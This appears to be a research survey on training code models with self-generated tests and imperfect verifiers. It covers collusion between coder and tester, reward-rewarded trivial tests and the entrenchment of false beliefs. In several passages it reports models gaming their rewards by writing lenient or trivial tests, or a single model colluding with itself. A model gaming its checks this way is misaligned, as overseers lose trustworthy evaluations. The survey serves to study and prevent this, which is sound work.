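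Studies disagree on whether small models do better when they use their own tests to choose among their programs. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, had Llama 3.1 8B write several programs for each MBPP task and ranked them by its own tests. The success rate fell from 38.6% for a single attempt to 35.0%. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, ran CodeT with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and eight programs per problem. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 30.2% for a single attempt to 39.0%. The models, prompts and selection rules all differ, but a model with less reliable tests would produce the drop in the first study.

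### Training on agreement: Sol-Ver

Lin and colleagues built a training system, Sol-Ver, on the same idea. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 103,000 programming problems, then several programs and a set of tests for each problem. If a program passed all the tests, Sol-Ver treated both the program and the tests as correct. The training used no human tests or reference solutions.

Sol-Ver trains the model in two steps. The first uses the programs and tests that agree as worked examples. The second uses pairs. For the coder, it makes a program that passed more probable relative to one that failed the same tests. For the tester, it makes the expected output that matched the program's more probable relative to other outputs the model proposed for the same input.

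The coder and the tester are both rewarded when the program and the test agree. If a wrong program agrees with a wrong test, training makes the model more likely to produce the pair again.

Sol-Ver includes several safeguards against this. The model works out each expected output several times and keeps the most common answer, which removes occasional mistakes but not ones the model makes consistently. The loop also picks tests that run as many branches of the program as possible and prefers tests with varied outputs, since a program that always returns True passes any suite in which every expected answer is True.

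Requiring a program to pass every test seems to matter a great deal. In the first round, only 45% of the problems produced a program that passed all its tests. When Lin and colleagues relaxed the rule to accept programs that passed any of the tests, the number of training pairs rose from 12,525 to 25,525, but the trained model did worse. Its score on MBPP was 36.0%, compared with 40.8% under the strict rule, and below the 38.6% it scored before any training. On LiveCodeBench it scored 22.4%, compared with 26.0% under the strict rule, but still above the 18.2% it scored before training.

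The tests improved from round to round. For a function that converts seconds into whole minutes, the first-round model's test gave 3 minutes as the correct output for 3,781 seconds. The second-round model's test gave 61, and the third-round model's gave 63, which is right. But requiring MBPP solutions to agree with tests from the first two rounds only raised test accuracy from 51.0% to 51.1%, presumably because the two models, one a later version of the other, already agreed on three quarters of the cases.

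### Why an obvious reward produces trivial tests

Reinforcement learning that rewards a tester only when correct programs pass its tests can make it drift toward tests that accept almost any program. This reward discourages tests that reject correct programs, but it also gives full marks to a test that accepts every program, and such tests are the easiest to write. For example, almost any attempt at a function that finds the second-largest value in a list will return 1 for [1, 2]. Nunez and Najafirad call this drift "permissiveness collapse".

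Rewarding a test when programs fail it has the opposite flaw. Every program, including the correct ones, fails a test with an impossible expected value, so that test gets the maximum reward. Tests should be rewarded for separating good programs from bad ones, but that requires knowing which programs are good.

The system that Wang, Yang and colleagues built, called CURE, gets this knowledge from the tests that come with each problem. One model writes 16 programs and 16 tests per problem, and CURE calls a program correct if it passes all the supplied tests. The coder's reward is the number of supplied tests that the program passes. The tester's reward depends on how the new test treats the 16 programs:

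- if the test accepts every correct program, the reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects;
- if it rejects even one correct program, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs it accepts.

Nunez and Najafirad's CoVer system scores the coder by the share of supplied tests its program passes. It scores a new test by mutual information, which measures how much passing or failing that test reveals about the share of supplied tests a program passes. Mutual information ignores direction, so a test that accepts exactly the bad programs would score as well as one that accepts exactly the good ones. CoVer therefore gives a test a score of zero unless better programs are more likely to pass it.

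The following table applies the rules to four tests and eight programs, four of them correct:

| Test | Reward if all correct programs pass | Reward for the share of programs that fail | CURE | CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts the four correct programs only | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 bit |
| Accepts the four wrong programs only (shared misreading) | 0 | 0.5 | −4 | 0 |

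The first rule rewards the useless test as much as the ideal one, and the second gives the impossible test the highest reward. CURE and CoVer both reward the ideal test most. They also stop rewarding tests that contain a shared misreading, but only because programs with that misreading have already failed the supplied tests. If no supplied test includes a list with repeated values, CURE counts programs with the misreading as correct, along with the right one. A new test that exposes the misreading then fails programs counted as correct, so it gets no reward.

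CURE's ablation, a comparison with part of the system switched off, shows the drift in practice. When the tester earned 1 if all correct programs passed and 0 otherwise, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the right tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones. With CURE's own reward, they passed 36.5% and 9.1%. These rates are a and b in the margin formula, so CURE's reward widens the margin by lowering both. The drop in b means that wrong code and wrong tests agree less often.

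CoVer scores each program by the share of supplied tests it passes, which matters early in training, when hardly any program passes them all. With a right-or-wrong label, nearly all programs would be wrong, and model-written tests would have almost no differences to detect. With the share, a model-written test earns a reward for distinguishing a program that passes six of seven supplied tests from one that passes two. Replacing the share with a right-or-wrong label lowered the final score by 1.19 points.

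CoVer also filters out repetitive tests. It draws 32 tests per problem and ranks broken tests, tests with the same input and tests with identical verdicts on all programs last. Keeping only the top 16 scored 1.67 points higher than using all 32.

### Two models with opposed rewards: Code-A1

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a tradeoff in showing the tester the code. A tester that can read the program can write tests that target its weak spots. But if the same model wrote the program, it can earn an easy reward by writing trivial tests, because what it gains as a coder makes up for what it loses as a tester. Hiding the code removes that incentive and makes the tests generic.

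Code-A1 uses one model to write code and another to write tests, and gives them opposed rewards. The tester gains nothing from writing lenient tests, so it can safely see the code. The coder's reward is the share of tests it passes, averaged over the tester's new tests and a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier attempts at the same problem failed. Half of the tester's reward is for writing valid tests, and the other half is for writing tests that are harder to pass than those in the Mistake Book.

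The two models start as copies of the same model, so separating them removes the incentive to collude, but they still tend to make the same mistakes. To catch these, Code-A1 runs each test's input through a reference solution for the problem and corrects the tester's expected output if it is wrong. In the second-largest example, [5, 5, 4] → 5 would become [5, 5, 4] → 4, and the test would then catch the misreading. But if the code doesn't account for repeated values and the tester doesn't write a test that includes them, the mistake can still go undetected.

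The tester's reward had to include both validity and difficulty. When Wang, Yan and colleagues rewarded validity alone, the tester learned to write trivial tests, and the coder's reward rose without a matching gain in skill. When they rewarded difficulty alone, training became unstable and the tester wrote much worse tests. Hiding the program from the tester lowered the coder's score on HumanEval+ from 72.7% to 68.7%.

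In one example, the task was to find all sets of three numbers in a list that sum to zero. The coder's program mishandled repeated triples, but it passed the dataset's tests and the tests the tester wrote before training. After training, the tester tried inputs such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug.

### What the gains amount to

Every one of these systems reports better code. The scores below are percentages of benchmark problems solved:

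| System | Ground truth it keeps | Model and benchmarks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT (selection only) | none | Qwen2.5 7B, five benchmarks | 30.2 | 39.0 (best of 8) |
| Sol-Ver | none | Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 38.6 | 41.0 |
| Sol-Ver | none | Llama 3.1 8B, LiveCodeBench | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| CURE | supplied tests | Qwen2.5 7B, five benchmarks | 30.2 | 34.5 |
| CURE | supplied tests | Qwen2.5 14B, five benchmarks | 35.8 | 42.1 |
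| CoVer | supplied tests | Qwen2.5 7B, five benchmarks | 30.2 | 35.9 |
| CoVer | supplied tests | Qwen2.5 14B, five benchmarks | 35.8 | 42.9 |
| Code-A1 | reference solutions | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, three benchmarks | 51.2 | 57.0 |
| Code-A1 | reference solutions | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, three benchmarks | 68.4 | 70.7 |

In CURE and CoVer, the supplied tests determine the coder's reward, and model-written tests play no part in it. A misreading shared by the code and the model-written tests can therefore corrupt that reward only where the supplied tests miss it too. Writing tests helps the coder indirectly, because both roles share one set of weights, and the tests also help the model choose between several finished programs.

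CoVer's ablation separates these effects for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training the coder alone on the supplied tests raised the average from 30.2% to 33.5%. Adding a tester with the naive reward raised it to 33.9%, and the full system reached 35.9%. Ordinary RLVR therefore accounts for 3.3 points of the gain, and a well-rewarded tester for the other 2.4. Two independent training runs of the full system differed by 0.6 points, so the naive tester's 0.4-point gain is indistinguishable from noise.

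Code-A1 trains its coder on model-written tests with corrected answers. The fair comparison is with a coder trained on the dataset's own tests, which Code-A1 beat by 0.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 1.0 at 3 billion and 0.4 at 7 billion. The paper describes those tests as human-annotated, although the dataset's creators call the dataset, KodCode, synthetic. A third version used one model for both roles and hid the code from the tester. It trailed the coder trained on the dataset's tests by less than half a point at the two smaller sizes and matched it at 7 billion. Those margins are small, but matching existing tests is valuable if the alternative is to pay people to write more.

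There is also a good argument that writing tests is easier than writing the code. A correct program must handle every case, but a useful test needs only one input and its correct output, and the model can choose an input it can work out by hand. After training with CURE, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 12.1% of a set of Codeforces contest problems on the first attempt, but 82.3% of the tests it wrote for them were correct. The tests were also hard enough to be useful. When the model used 16 of them to choose among 16 programs, it solved 25.9% of the problems, compared with 12.5% for the untrained model using the same procedure.

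Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried removing the supplied tests. They had a 4-billion-parameter model already trained with CURE write the tests, and used those as the only reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The gains came close to those from supplied tests. But the tester had itself been trained with supplied tests, and it was a different model that was much better at programming. It reasons at length before answering and solves 74.9% of LiveCodeBench, compared with 33.5% for the 14-billion-parameter model before this training. The result supports having a strong model write tests for a weaker one, but it is less relevant to a model testing its own code.

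*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went furthest without ground truth. It improves a pool of 16 programs and 16 tests while it works on a problem, with no training and therefore no rewards. The model first lists possible approaches and how each might fail, and aims half of its tests at those failures. It works out the answer for each input four times and keeps the test only if at least three answers agree.

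CoSPlay then runs every program on every test and updates both pools for up to five rounds. It replaces programs that fail every test. It also replaces the test that the fewest programs pass, provided at least one does, because a wrong program and a wrong test may share a mistake. It asks the model to repair programs that fail the test with the most passes, and it replaces tests that all programs pass or all fail. If several programs tie at the end, CoSPlay runs them on random inputs and picks one from the largest group with matching outputs.

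On four benchmarks, choosing the best of 16 programs with this procedure raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.1% to 33.2%. The CURE-trained model of the same size reached 32.9% with ordinary selection. The accuracy of the tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%.

The procedure assumes, as CodeT does, that wrong programs disagree with one another. Hu and colleagues found that wrong programs mostly fell into groups of one or two, while correct ones formed large groups. This doesn't necessarily contradict the tight clusters that Ma and colleagues found, because Ma and colleagues compared patterns of errors across models and people, whereas Hu and colleagues compared exact outputs from a single model on one problem at a time. Matching outputs can be good evidence on most problems and still mislead on those the model keeps misunderstanding in the same way.

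CoSPlay replaces tests that few programs pass, and this rule fails when most of the programs share the tests' mistake. In the example of finding the second-largest number, two of the three programs pass the wrong tests, so those tests look well supported. Only one program would pass the correct test, [5, 5, 4] → 4, so CoSPlay would replace it.

Hu and colleagues also describe a lower limit on model ability. If the model is too weak for a set of problems, too few of its first tests are right, and passing more of them no longer indicates a better program. Wrong tests and the programs that happen to pass them can then dominate, and the rounds of repair bring no steady improvement. Strong models, however, leave less to repair. The gain was 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters, and 1.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

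Nunez and Najafirad considered training CoVer without supplied tests, for example by treating the majority verdict of the generated tests as the truth. They left this to future work because the system would have to handle trivial tests and what they call "coordinated hallucinations" between coder and tester.

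## Can a self-training loop correct a false belief the model holds?

When a self-training loop grades a model's answers against the model's own majority answer, nothing in the loop shows when the majority is wrong. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) concluded that rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence all sharpen the preferences the model started with. Such training therefore entrenches an error the model already favours, although it helps when the favoured answer is right.

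Running a program in the Python interpreter shows what it does, regardless of what the model expects. But in many loops the model wrote the program, so a false belief about what the program should do can be built into the code and go uncorrected when it runs.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, tested which errors a loop with an execution key can remove. They define a false belief as a wrong rule that a model applies consistently, such as reading "at most 7" as "less than 7".

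### The loop and the four beliefs

The experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with expert iteration. Each round starts with 3,000 requests for new tasks, 30% of them on topics related to the beliefs under study. Every task asks what a piece of code prints. For tasks about Python, the model writes a short program. For tasks about wording, it writes a one-sentence specification, a program that implements it, and one call to that program.

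The model then attempts each task eight times. It sees the program if the task is about Python, but only the specification and the call if the task is about wording. The loop keeps tasks where one to seven attempts match the answer key, trains the model on up to two matching attempts per task, and starts the next round with the trained model.

Chauhan and colleagues chose output prediction over code writing because a model that is wrong about how Python's `round` behaves can still write a program that calls `round` and passes its tests. The tests never check what the model believes `round` returns.

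They studied four beliefs:

| False belief | Example | Right answer | Answer under the belief | Share of samples giving that answer at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `round` takes exact halves away from zero | `round(54.5)` | 54 | 55 | 61% |
| `//` and `%` round the quotient towards zero | `-7 // 2` | −4 | −3 | 41% |
| "At most n" means less than n | How many values in [3, 7, 7, 9] are at most 7? | 3 | 1 | 92% or 75% |
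| "The k-th smallest" counts from zero | The 2nd smallest value in [4, 6, 9] | 6 | 9 | 100% or 99% |

The two errors about Python were already in the model. People make the rounding error too. When someone reported Python's rounding as a bug, the Python developer Serhiy Storchaka (2018) replied that it works as documented, since ties go to the even choice. The two misreadings were rare in the original model, so Chauhan and colleagues added them by fine-tuning it on examples. They made a strong version and a weak version, so the last column gives two figures.

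### What a correction needs

Suppose the planted model writes the "at most 7" task in the table. Three things, which Chauhan and colleagues call gates, must happen before training on that task can correct the misreading.

- **Generation.** The model must write a task on which the belief gives a wrong answer. [3, 7, 7, 9] qualifies, but [3, 5, 9] does not, because two of its values are at most 7 under either reading.
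- **Key.** The answer key must contradict the belief. If the key is 1, the loop rewards the misreading.
- **Passage.** At least one of the eight attempts must match the key. If the key is 3 and the model answers 1 every time, the loop throws the task away.

The planted model had no trouble with generation, since its tasks about "at most" almost always included the limit in the list, as the examples used to plant the false belief had. The outcome depended on the next two gates.

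### A key from the model's own code

In one version of the loop, the answer key was the output of the program the model wrote for its own specification. Chauhan and colleagues audited three rounds of these tasks. In all 1,302 tasks whose calls they could check, the key was the "less than" count. In the first round after strong planting, 21 of the 22 "at most" tasks that reached training had the wrong key. After weak planting, 88 of 90 did.

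In a second version, the original model, from before the planting, read the same specification and wrote its own program, and the key was that program's output. A control version never trained on "at most" tasks at all. The table gives the share of samples with the right answer after three rounds, on test items where the limit is in the list:

| Run | Before the loop | Key from the model's own code | No "at most" tasks | Key from the original model's code |
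|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, run 1 | 3% | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Strong planting, run 2 | 3% | 1% | 2% | 28% |
| Weak planting, run 1 | 5% | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| Weak planting, run 2 | 5% | 3% | 4% | 29% |

Three more rounds of the first run took the right answers to 88% and left the misreading on 3% of samples.

The own-code result is true almost by construction, as Chauhan and colleagues admit. Once the model has written `x < 7` for "at most 7", running the code cannot reveal the mistake. This makes the result the one in the experiment most likely to hold for larger models. The weakly planted model also became more consistent in its error under this key. Its share of "less than" answers rose from 75% to 83% in one run and 88% in the other, mainly because it made fewer counting mistakes under the same misreading.

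In one run of the control version, the share of "less than" answers after weak planting fell from 75% to 61%, but right answers did not increase. The model gave more answers that were wrong in other ways, so anyone who tracked only the "less than" answers would have recorded a partial fix.

### When the model never hits the key

A mostly correct answer key did little to fix the other misreading, in which the model counts from zero when asked for "the k-th smallest". In the first round after strong planting, the original model's key was right on 395 of 428 tasks, but the planted model counted from zero on nearly every attempt, so almost none of its answers matched. Over six rounds the loop admitted 73 tasks on this topic, four of them with the wrong key, and the misreading fell from 100% of samples to 96%.

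The model held its misreading of "at most" slightly less firmly, which was enough for the loop to start correcting it. In the first strong run, the loop admitted 9 "at most" tasks in the first round, then 38, 76 and 114 in the next three. Each round of training made right answers more common, so more tasks passed in the next one.

Even those first 9 were fewer than one might expect. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of being right, as the test items suggest, about 22% of the tasks would have had at least one right attempt in eight, but only 2% (9 of 461) reached training. The right answers must have clustered on a few tasks or been less common on the model's own tasks than on the test items.

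GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Two papers address this problem in other settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming problems that the starting model never solved. Plain GRPO made no progress on them, so training began with partial credit for each test passed and later switched to an all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit does not help when the whole answer is a single number. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints for questions on which the whole group failed. This model is given a failed attempt and a reference solution, and the method rejects hints that give the answer away. If the reference solution contained the misreading, the hints would presumably teach it. Chauhan and colleagues suggest using hints or more samples to start a correction, but did not try either.

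The gates do not predict when a belief will change. In one later run, the "k-th smallest" misreading began to decline after the loop had trained on only eight tasks about it, and it fell to 61% of samples. In a nearly identical run, the misreading was still at 98% when it had fallen to 90% in the first. Chauhan and colleagues do not know why. The number of "at most" tasks admitted in the first round did not predict the change either, since the run that admitted the fewest was the one that reached 58%.

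### Errors about Python itself

For the two natural errors, the key from execution worked. This table gives the share of samples that still showed the error after three rounds, in each of two runs:

| Answer key | Rounding error | Division error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 61%, 62% | 41%, 42% |
| Output from running the program | 4%, 4% | 10%, 6% |
| Model's predicted output, kept only if execution agrees | 16%, 19% | 5%, 17% |
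| Model's predicted output, unchecked | 67%, 42% | 36%, 23% |
| Output from running the program, no tasks that expose the errors | 37%, 56% | 33%, 39% |

These errors differ from the planted ones in where the disputed rule is. When the model writes `round(54.5)`, the rounding rule is inside Python, so running the program applies Python's rule whatever the model believes. But when the model writes `x < 7` for "at most 7", the disputed rule is in the program itself, and the interpreter has no access to the meaning of "at most".

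The model also held the natural errors less firmly, so more tasks passed the filter. In the first round of one run, 33 of the 60 tasks that exposed the rounding error reached training, as did 92 of the 128 that exposed the division error. But the model wrote fewer such tasks over time, and by the third round it wrote 20 for the rounding error and 24 for the division error.

Without execution, the key was the output that the model predicted for its own program. On those 60 rounding tasks, this prediction was right 22 times, matched the false belief 14 times and was wrong in some other way 24 times. Such an unchecked key is partly correct, which may explain why it weakened the errors in one run and hardly at all in the other. The control runs also drifted, by as much as 24 percentage points for the rounding error, so not all of the improvement in the other rows is due to the key.

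A larger experiment supports the idea that execution can teach a model what code does. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), Maimon, Yoran and colleagues recorded the line-by-line execution of millions of Python functions, had a model turn the records into prose, and discarded any explanation whose final output differed from the real one. Adding these explanations to the training data raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on a standard output-prediction benchmark from 37.5% to 68.0%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 48.5% to 75.5%.

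But the gains may not reach errors that the tasks do not cover. Python raises an error for `int("3.0")`, but the original model predicted in 14% of samples that the call would work. None of the tasks targeted this belief, and it became more common in every version that trained on Python tasks, rising to between 19% and 38% of samples.

### Absolute Zero

The best-known self-training loop that gets its answer keys by running code is *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). One model writes and solves its own problems, starting from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then trains on predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program from examples. Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model from 56.6%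 to 61.6% on code benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics.

The answers to the first two kinds of task depend only on what a program does, so the answer key produced by running the program is right by definition. The third kind also includes a message in which the model describes, in ordinary language, the program the solver should write. Absolute Zero does not check that message. The solver sees the message and half of the examples, and its program must pass the other half, which are hidden. If the model wrote a "less than" program but described it with "at most", a solver that read the message correctly would fail any hidden example that includes the limit, while a solver that also took "at most" to mean "less than" would pass.

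Absolute Zero also rewards the model for proposing hard problems, but gives no reward for a problem that the solver never solves. If a false belief makes the solver fail every attempt at a problem, the model gets no reward for proposing it, even though such problems are the most likely to correct the belief.

Before a problem enters the loop, Absolute Zero runs its program twice and admits the problem only if the program works and gives the same output both times. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, removed this filter from a similar loop, also with Qwen3-4B-Base. With the filter, accuracy on output prediction rose from 14% to about 70%, even when the solver's reward was only the share of its attempts that agreed with each other. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried. When the filter let through 20% of the programs it should have rejected,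 accuracy was still 65%, but at 40% the loop collapsed. Running the programs therefore helps greatly to keep such a loop stable. It removes programs that crash or give unpredictable results, but not those that run cleanly and implement the wrong thing.

### Corrections that overshoot

Chauhan and colleagues also tested the model on neighbours, which are items close to the old error where the old belief still gives the right answer. For "at most", these are lists that do not contain the limit. For example, two values in [3, 7, 9, 12] are at most 8, and the same two are less than 8, so a model that has learned the correct reading should still answer 2.

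In many samples it did not. As the correction took hold, the model increasingly counted one value too many. In the first strong run, the two rates rose together:

| Rounds of training | Right answers when the limit is in the list | Counts that are too high when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 7% |
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 58% | 38% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 5 | 83% | 40% |
| 6 | 88% | 46% |

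The other three runs reached 24%, 24% and 18% after three rounds. The rate never went above 7% when the answer key came from the model's own code or when there were no "at most" tasks.

The extra value was usually the next one above the limit. One sample listed 17 among the prices that are at most 16. On the 12 items where no value exceeded the limit, the model never counted too many, so it had not learned to always add one. It seems to have learned something closer to "count up to the nearest value at or above the limit", which gives the right answer whenever the limit is in the list. A test of only the corrected error would have shown 88% success after six rounds. Over the same rounds, the model's most probable answer on neighbours fell from right on 37 of 50 items to right on 23.

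There are at least three possible causes, and the experiment cannot separate them. First, across all the runs with the original model's key, only 4 of 10,924 "at most" tasks had a list without the limit, and every other correction fitted both the true rule and the wrong one. Second, planting the false belief may itself have taught the model to expect the limit in the list. Third, the filter selects attempts by their final answer, so it kept some wrong reasoning. In one kept attempt, the model set out to list the values below 9, left out the 9, included a 13 by mistake and arrived at the correct count. Of the 840 kept attempts that the researchers could analyse, 95 (11%) listed a value above the limit. In the first round the share was about a quarter, so much of the early training signal came from attempts in which two mistakes cancelled out.

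The natural errors left similar but less consistent traces. After the division error had faded, the model often added the divisor when it should not have, for example giving 9 for `-90 % 9`, which is 0. It did this on 29 to 38% of such items, compared with 10% before training. But a control run that had never trained on tasks exposing the error reached 19%, so the corrections were not the only cause. In one of two runs, the model also began to round some ties towards zero.

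### Asking for the missing cases

If one-sided tasks cause the overshoot, adding neighbouring tasks should reduce it. Chauhan and colleagues asked the planted model for tasks in which the limit does not appear in the list. None of the 2,061 tasks they could check met the request. Even for the original model, only 27% of tasks on these topics met it.

Both models often changed the specification instead of the list. In some tasks they wrote "assuming no value is exactly n" and then included n anyway. In others they wrote that "the cap value itself does not count", which makes the misreading correct. An answer key that follows such a specification agrees with the false belief, even if an error-free model wrote the key.

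The researchers' method for spotting neighbours did not work because of this. They had looked for tasks on which the original model's key matched the planted model's, expecting a match only when the limit was absent from the list. As a result, the loop in one run trained on 51 to 83 tasks per round that rewarded the "less than" count even though the limit was in the list. After three rounds, that run gave the right answer on 10% of samples, compared with 58% and 28% for the two ordinary strong runs. Neither of the two runs that used these requests contained any real neighbours, so whether neighbours prevent the overshoot remains untested. Chauhan and colleagues recommend checking a generated task's inputs directly, which would have taken one line of code here.

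### How far the result reaches

The loop ran for only three to six rounds and, in the runs on wording, trained on at most 466 examples per round. Each version had only two runs per planting strength, and the results varied widely. The same set-up gave 28% right answers in one run and 58% in another. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the original model's key beat both alternatives in all four runs. Several patterns from the first set of runs did not reappear in the second.

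Planted errors may also behave differently from natural ones. *Believe It or Not* (2025) shows that models mostly kept false facts through challenges and debate if they had learned them by fine-tuning on invented documents, but not if the facts came from prompts or direct edits to the model. Chauhan and colleagues planted their misreadings with repetitive examples, in which every program for "the k-th smallest" was the same line of code. A model that acquired the misreading from varied text might write more varied tasks, some of which could expose the error.

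The key writer is the most favourable feature of the design. Chauhan and colleagues planted the misreading of "at most" themselves, so they knew that the original model seldom made it. They describe the result as an upper bound on what a separate key writer can do. Developers who run a real loop do not know which errors their model has, so they cannot choose a key writer that is free of them. Even in this experiment, the original model counted from zero on 5 to 8% of tasks asking for "the k-th smallest" after strong planting, and on 26 to 34% after weak planting.

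A different model might write the key, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are generally accurate or come from the same developer. The models best suited to write a key are therefore also the most likely to share an error with another strong model. Chauhan and colleagues did not test a key writer from another model family.

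## Do checker errors only slow learning, or change what is learned?

The misreading of "at most" survived training because the model's own code produced the same wrong answer key every time. Most theory about imperfect checkers starts from the easier case of random errors, where the checker accepts every wrong attempt with one fixed probability and every correct attempt with another, regardless of what the attempt contains. These errors mostly slow learning, but real checkers' errors are seldom random.

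### What random errors do

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves under random errors. Take a single problem, and let p be the probability that the model writes a wrong solution. The average reward is the TPR for correct solutions and the FPR for wrong ones, so the two averages differ by J. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which leaves the difference alone, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p). In a large group, the average advantage of correct solutions therefore exceeds that of wrong ones by

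gap = J / σ(p)

Here σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)), where q = TPR(1 − p) + FPR × p is the share of attempts the checker accepts.

The gap then has to change p. Rad and colleagues treat the model as adjusting one number, the log-odds of a wrong solution. GRPO can only compare correct and wrong attempts if it draws both, so the average push on the log-odds is p(1 − p) times the gap. A small change in the log-odds moves p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the factor appears twice:

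dp/dt = −η × (J / σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the model learns the problem. If J is 0, p stays where it is on average. If J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and the model unlearns whatever it could do. A checker that accepts 60% of correct attempts and 50% of wrong ones would, on this account, still teach the model to solve the problem eventually.

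Accepted work can be mostly wrong and still be much better than the model's attempts. In the earlier example, where a checker had a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10 and the model solved the problem 2% of the time, 84% of the accepted work was wrong, compared with 98% of the attempts. If a model trained by rejection fine-tuning reproduced its kept data exactly, each round would multiply the odds of a correct solution by TPR/FPR, or 9.5, and the success rate would rise from 2% to 16%, then 65%, then 95% over three rounds.

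Under GRPO, the errors slow learning more on the hard problem than on an easy one. For a problem the model solves half the time, the formula predicts that the model learns at 85% of the speed it would with a perfect checker. For the 2% problem it predicts 37%, because accepted wrong attempts add a lot of variation to rewards that would otherwise be nearly all 0. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb, that a checker with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as much training, therefore holds for medium-difficulty problems but is too optimistic for hard ones.

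The conclusion that checker errors only slow learning also assumes that training runs long enough and that nothing counteracts the reward. If GRPO includes its penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, p settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty. Checker errors reduce J, which weakens that pull, so they also lower the final success rate.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the verdicts independently at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training:

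| Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | J | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction changed where the formula predicts. The collapse in the last row was much faster than such a small negative J would produce. Rad and colleagues suggest this happened because the failing model wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero. The experiment does not show that noisy and clean training reach the same result, because none of the noisy runs had caught up when training stopped.

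In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives hurt learning more than false negatives, as the formula predicts for a model that usually fails. At the starting success rate, J/σ(p) is 1.56 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives. With groups of only eight attempts, as in this experiment, the predicted lead of the checker with only false negatives shrinks to about 25%.

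### How much random error training tolerates

Two studies have found that models still learn when a large share of verdicts is wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on the short Python exercises of MBPP and reversed all the verdicts in a group with a fixed probability. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean result. It was 2.0 points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

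Reversing every verdict in a group multiplies each advantage by −1. If this happens with probability f, the average signal is (1 − 2f) times the clean one, so at 30% it is 60% weaker but still points the right way. Reversing the verdicts on individual attempts does more harm, because it scrambles the ranking inside the group. At a 10% rate, both kinds of error have the same J, but the final score was 0.863 with individual reversals and 0.883 with whole-group ones, against 0.884 with no errors. Only two runs support the figure for individual reversals. Plesner and colleagues drew the reversals afresh each time a problem came up, so no wrong program was reliably accepted.

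Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, did much the same in mathematics with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with accurate rewards. At 50%, where the reward carries no information, training collapsed.

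This benchmark is a weak test of checker quality. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, and it still peaked at 70.21%. Most of the climb from 5% evidently needs no information about correctness, so a faulty checker can do little to reduce it. Checker accuracy mattered more when *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained a Qwen math model on freshly generated arithmetic, which the model could not have seen before. Accurate rewards gave steady gains, random or incorrect ones gave marginal and unstable gains at best, and reversed ones made performance collapse.

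Tolerance of checker errors also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' set-up at 30% reversals, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only a delay. They also cite a study in which independent flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points depending on the model, though part of that loss may come from omitting GRPO's limit on update size.

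### The case against tolerance

Zhu and Kang (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) reject the claim that reinforcement learning is robust to bad data. Earlier work had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answer keys did almost as well as one trained on right ones. Those keys were answers from a Qwen math model that had been marked wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of them were correct. Some problems have several valid answers, and the original matcher had missed some equivalent forms.

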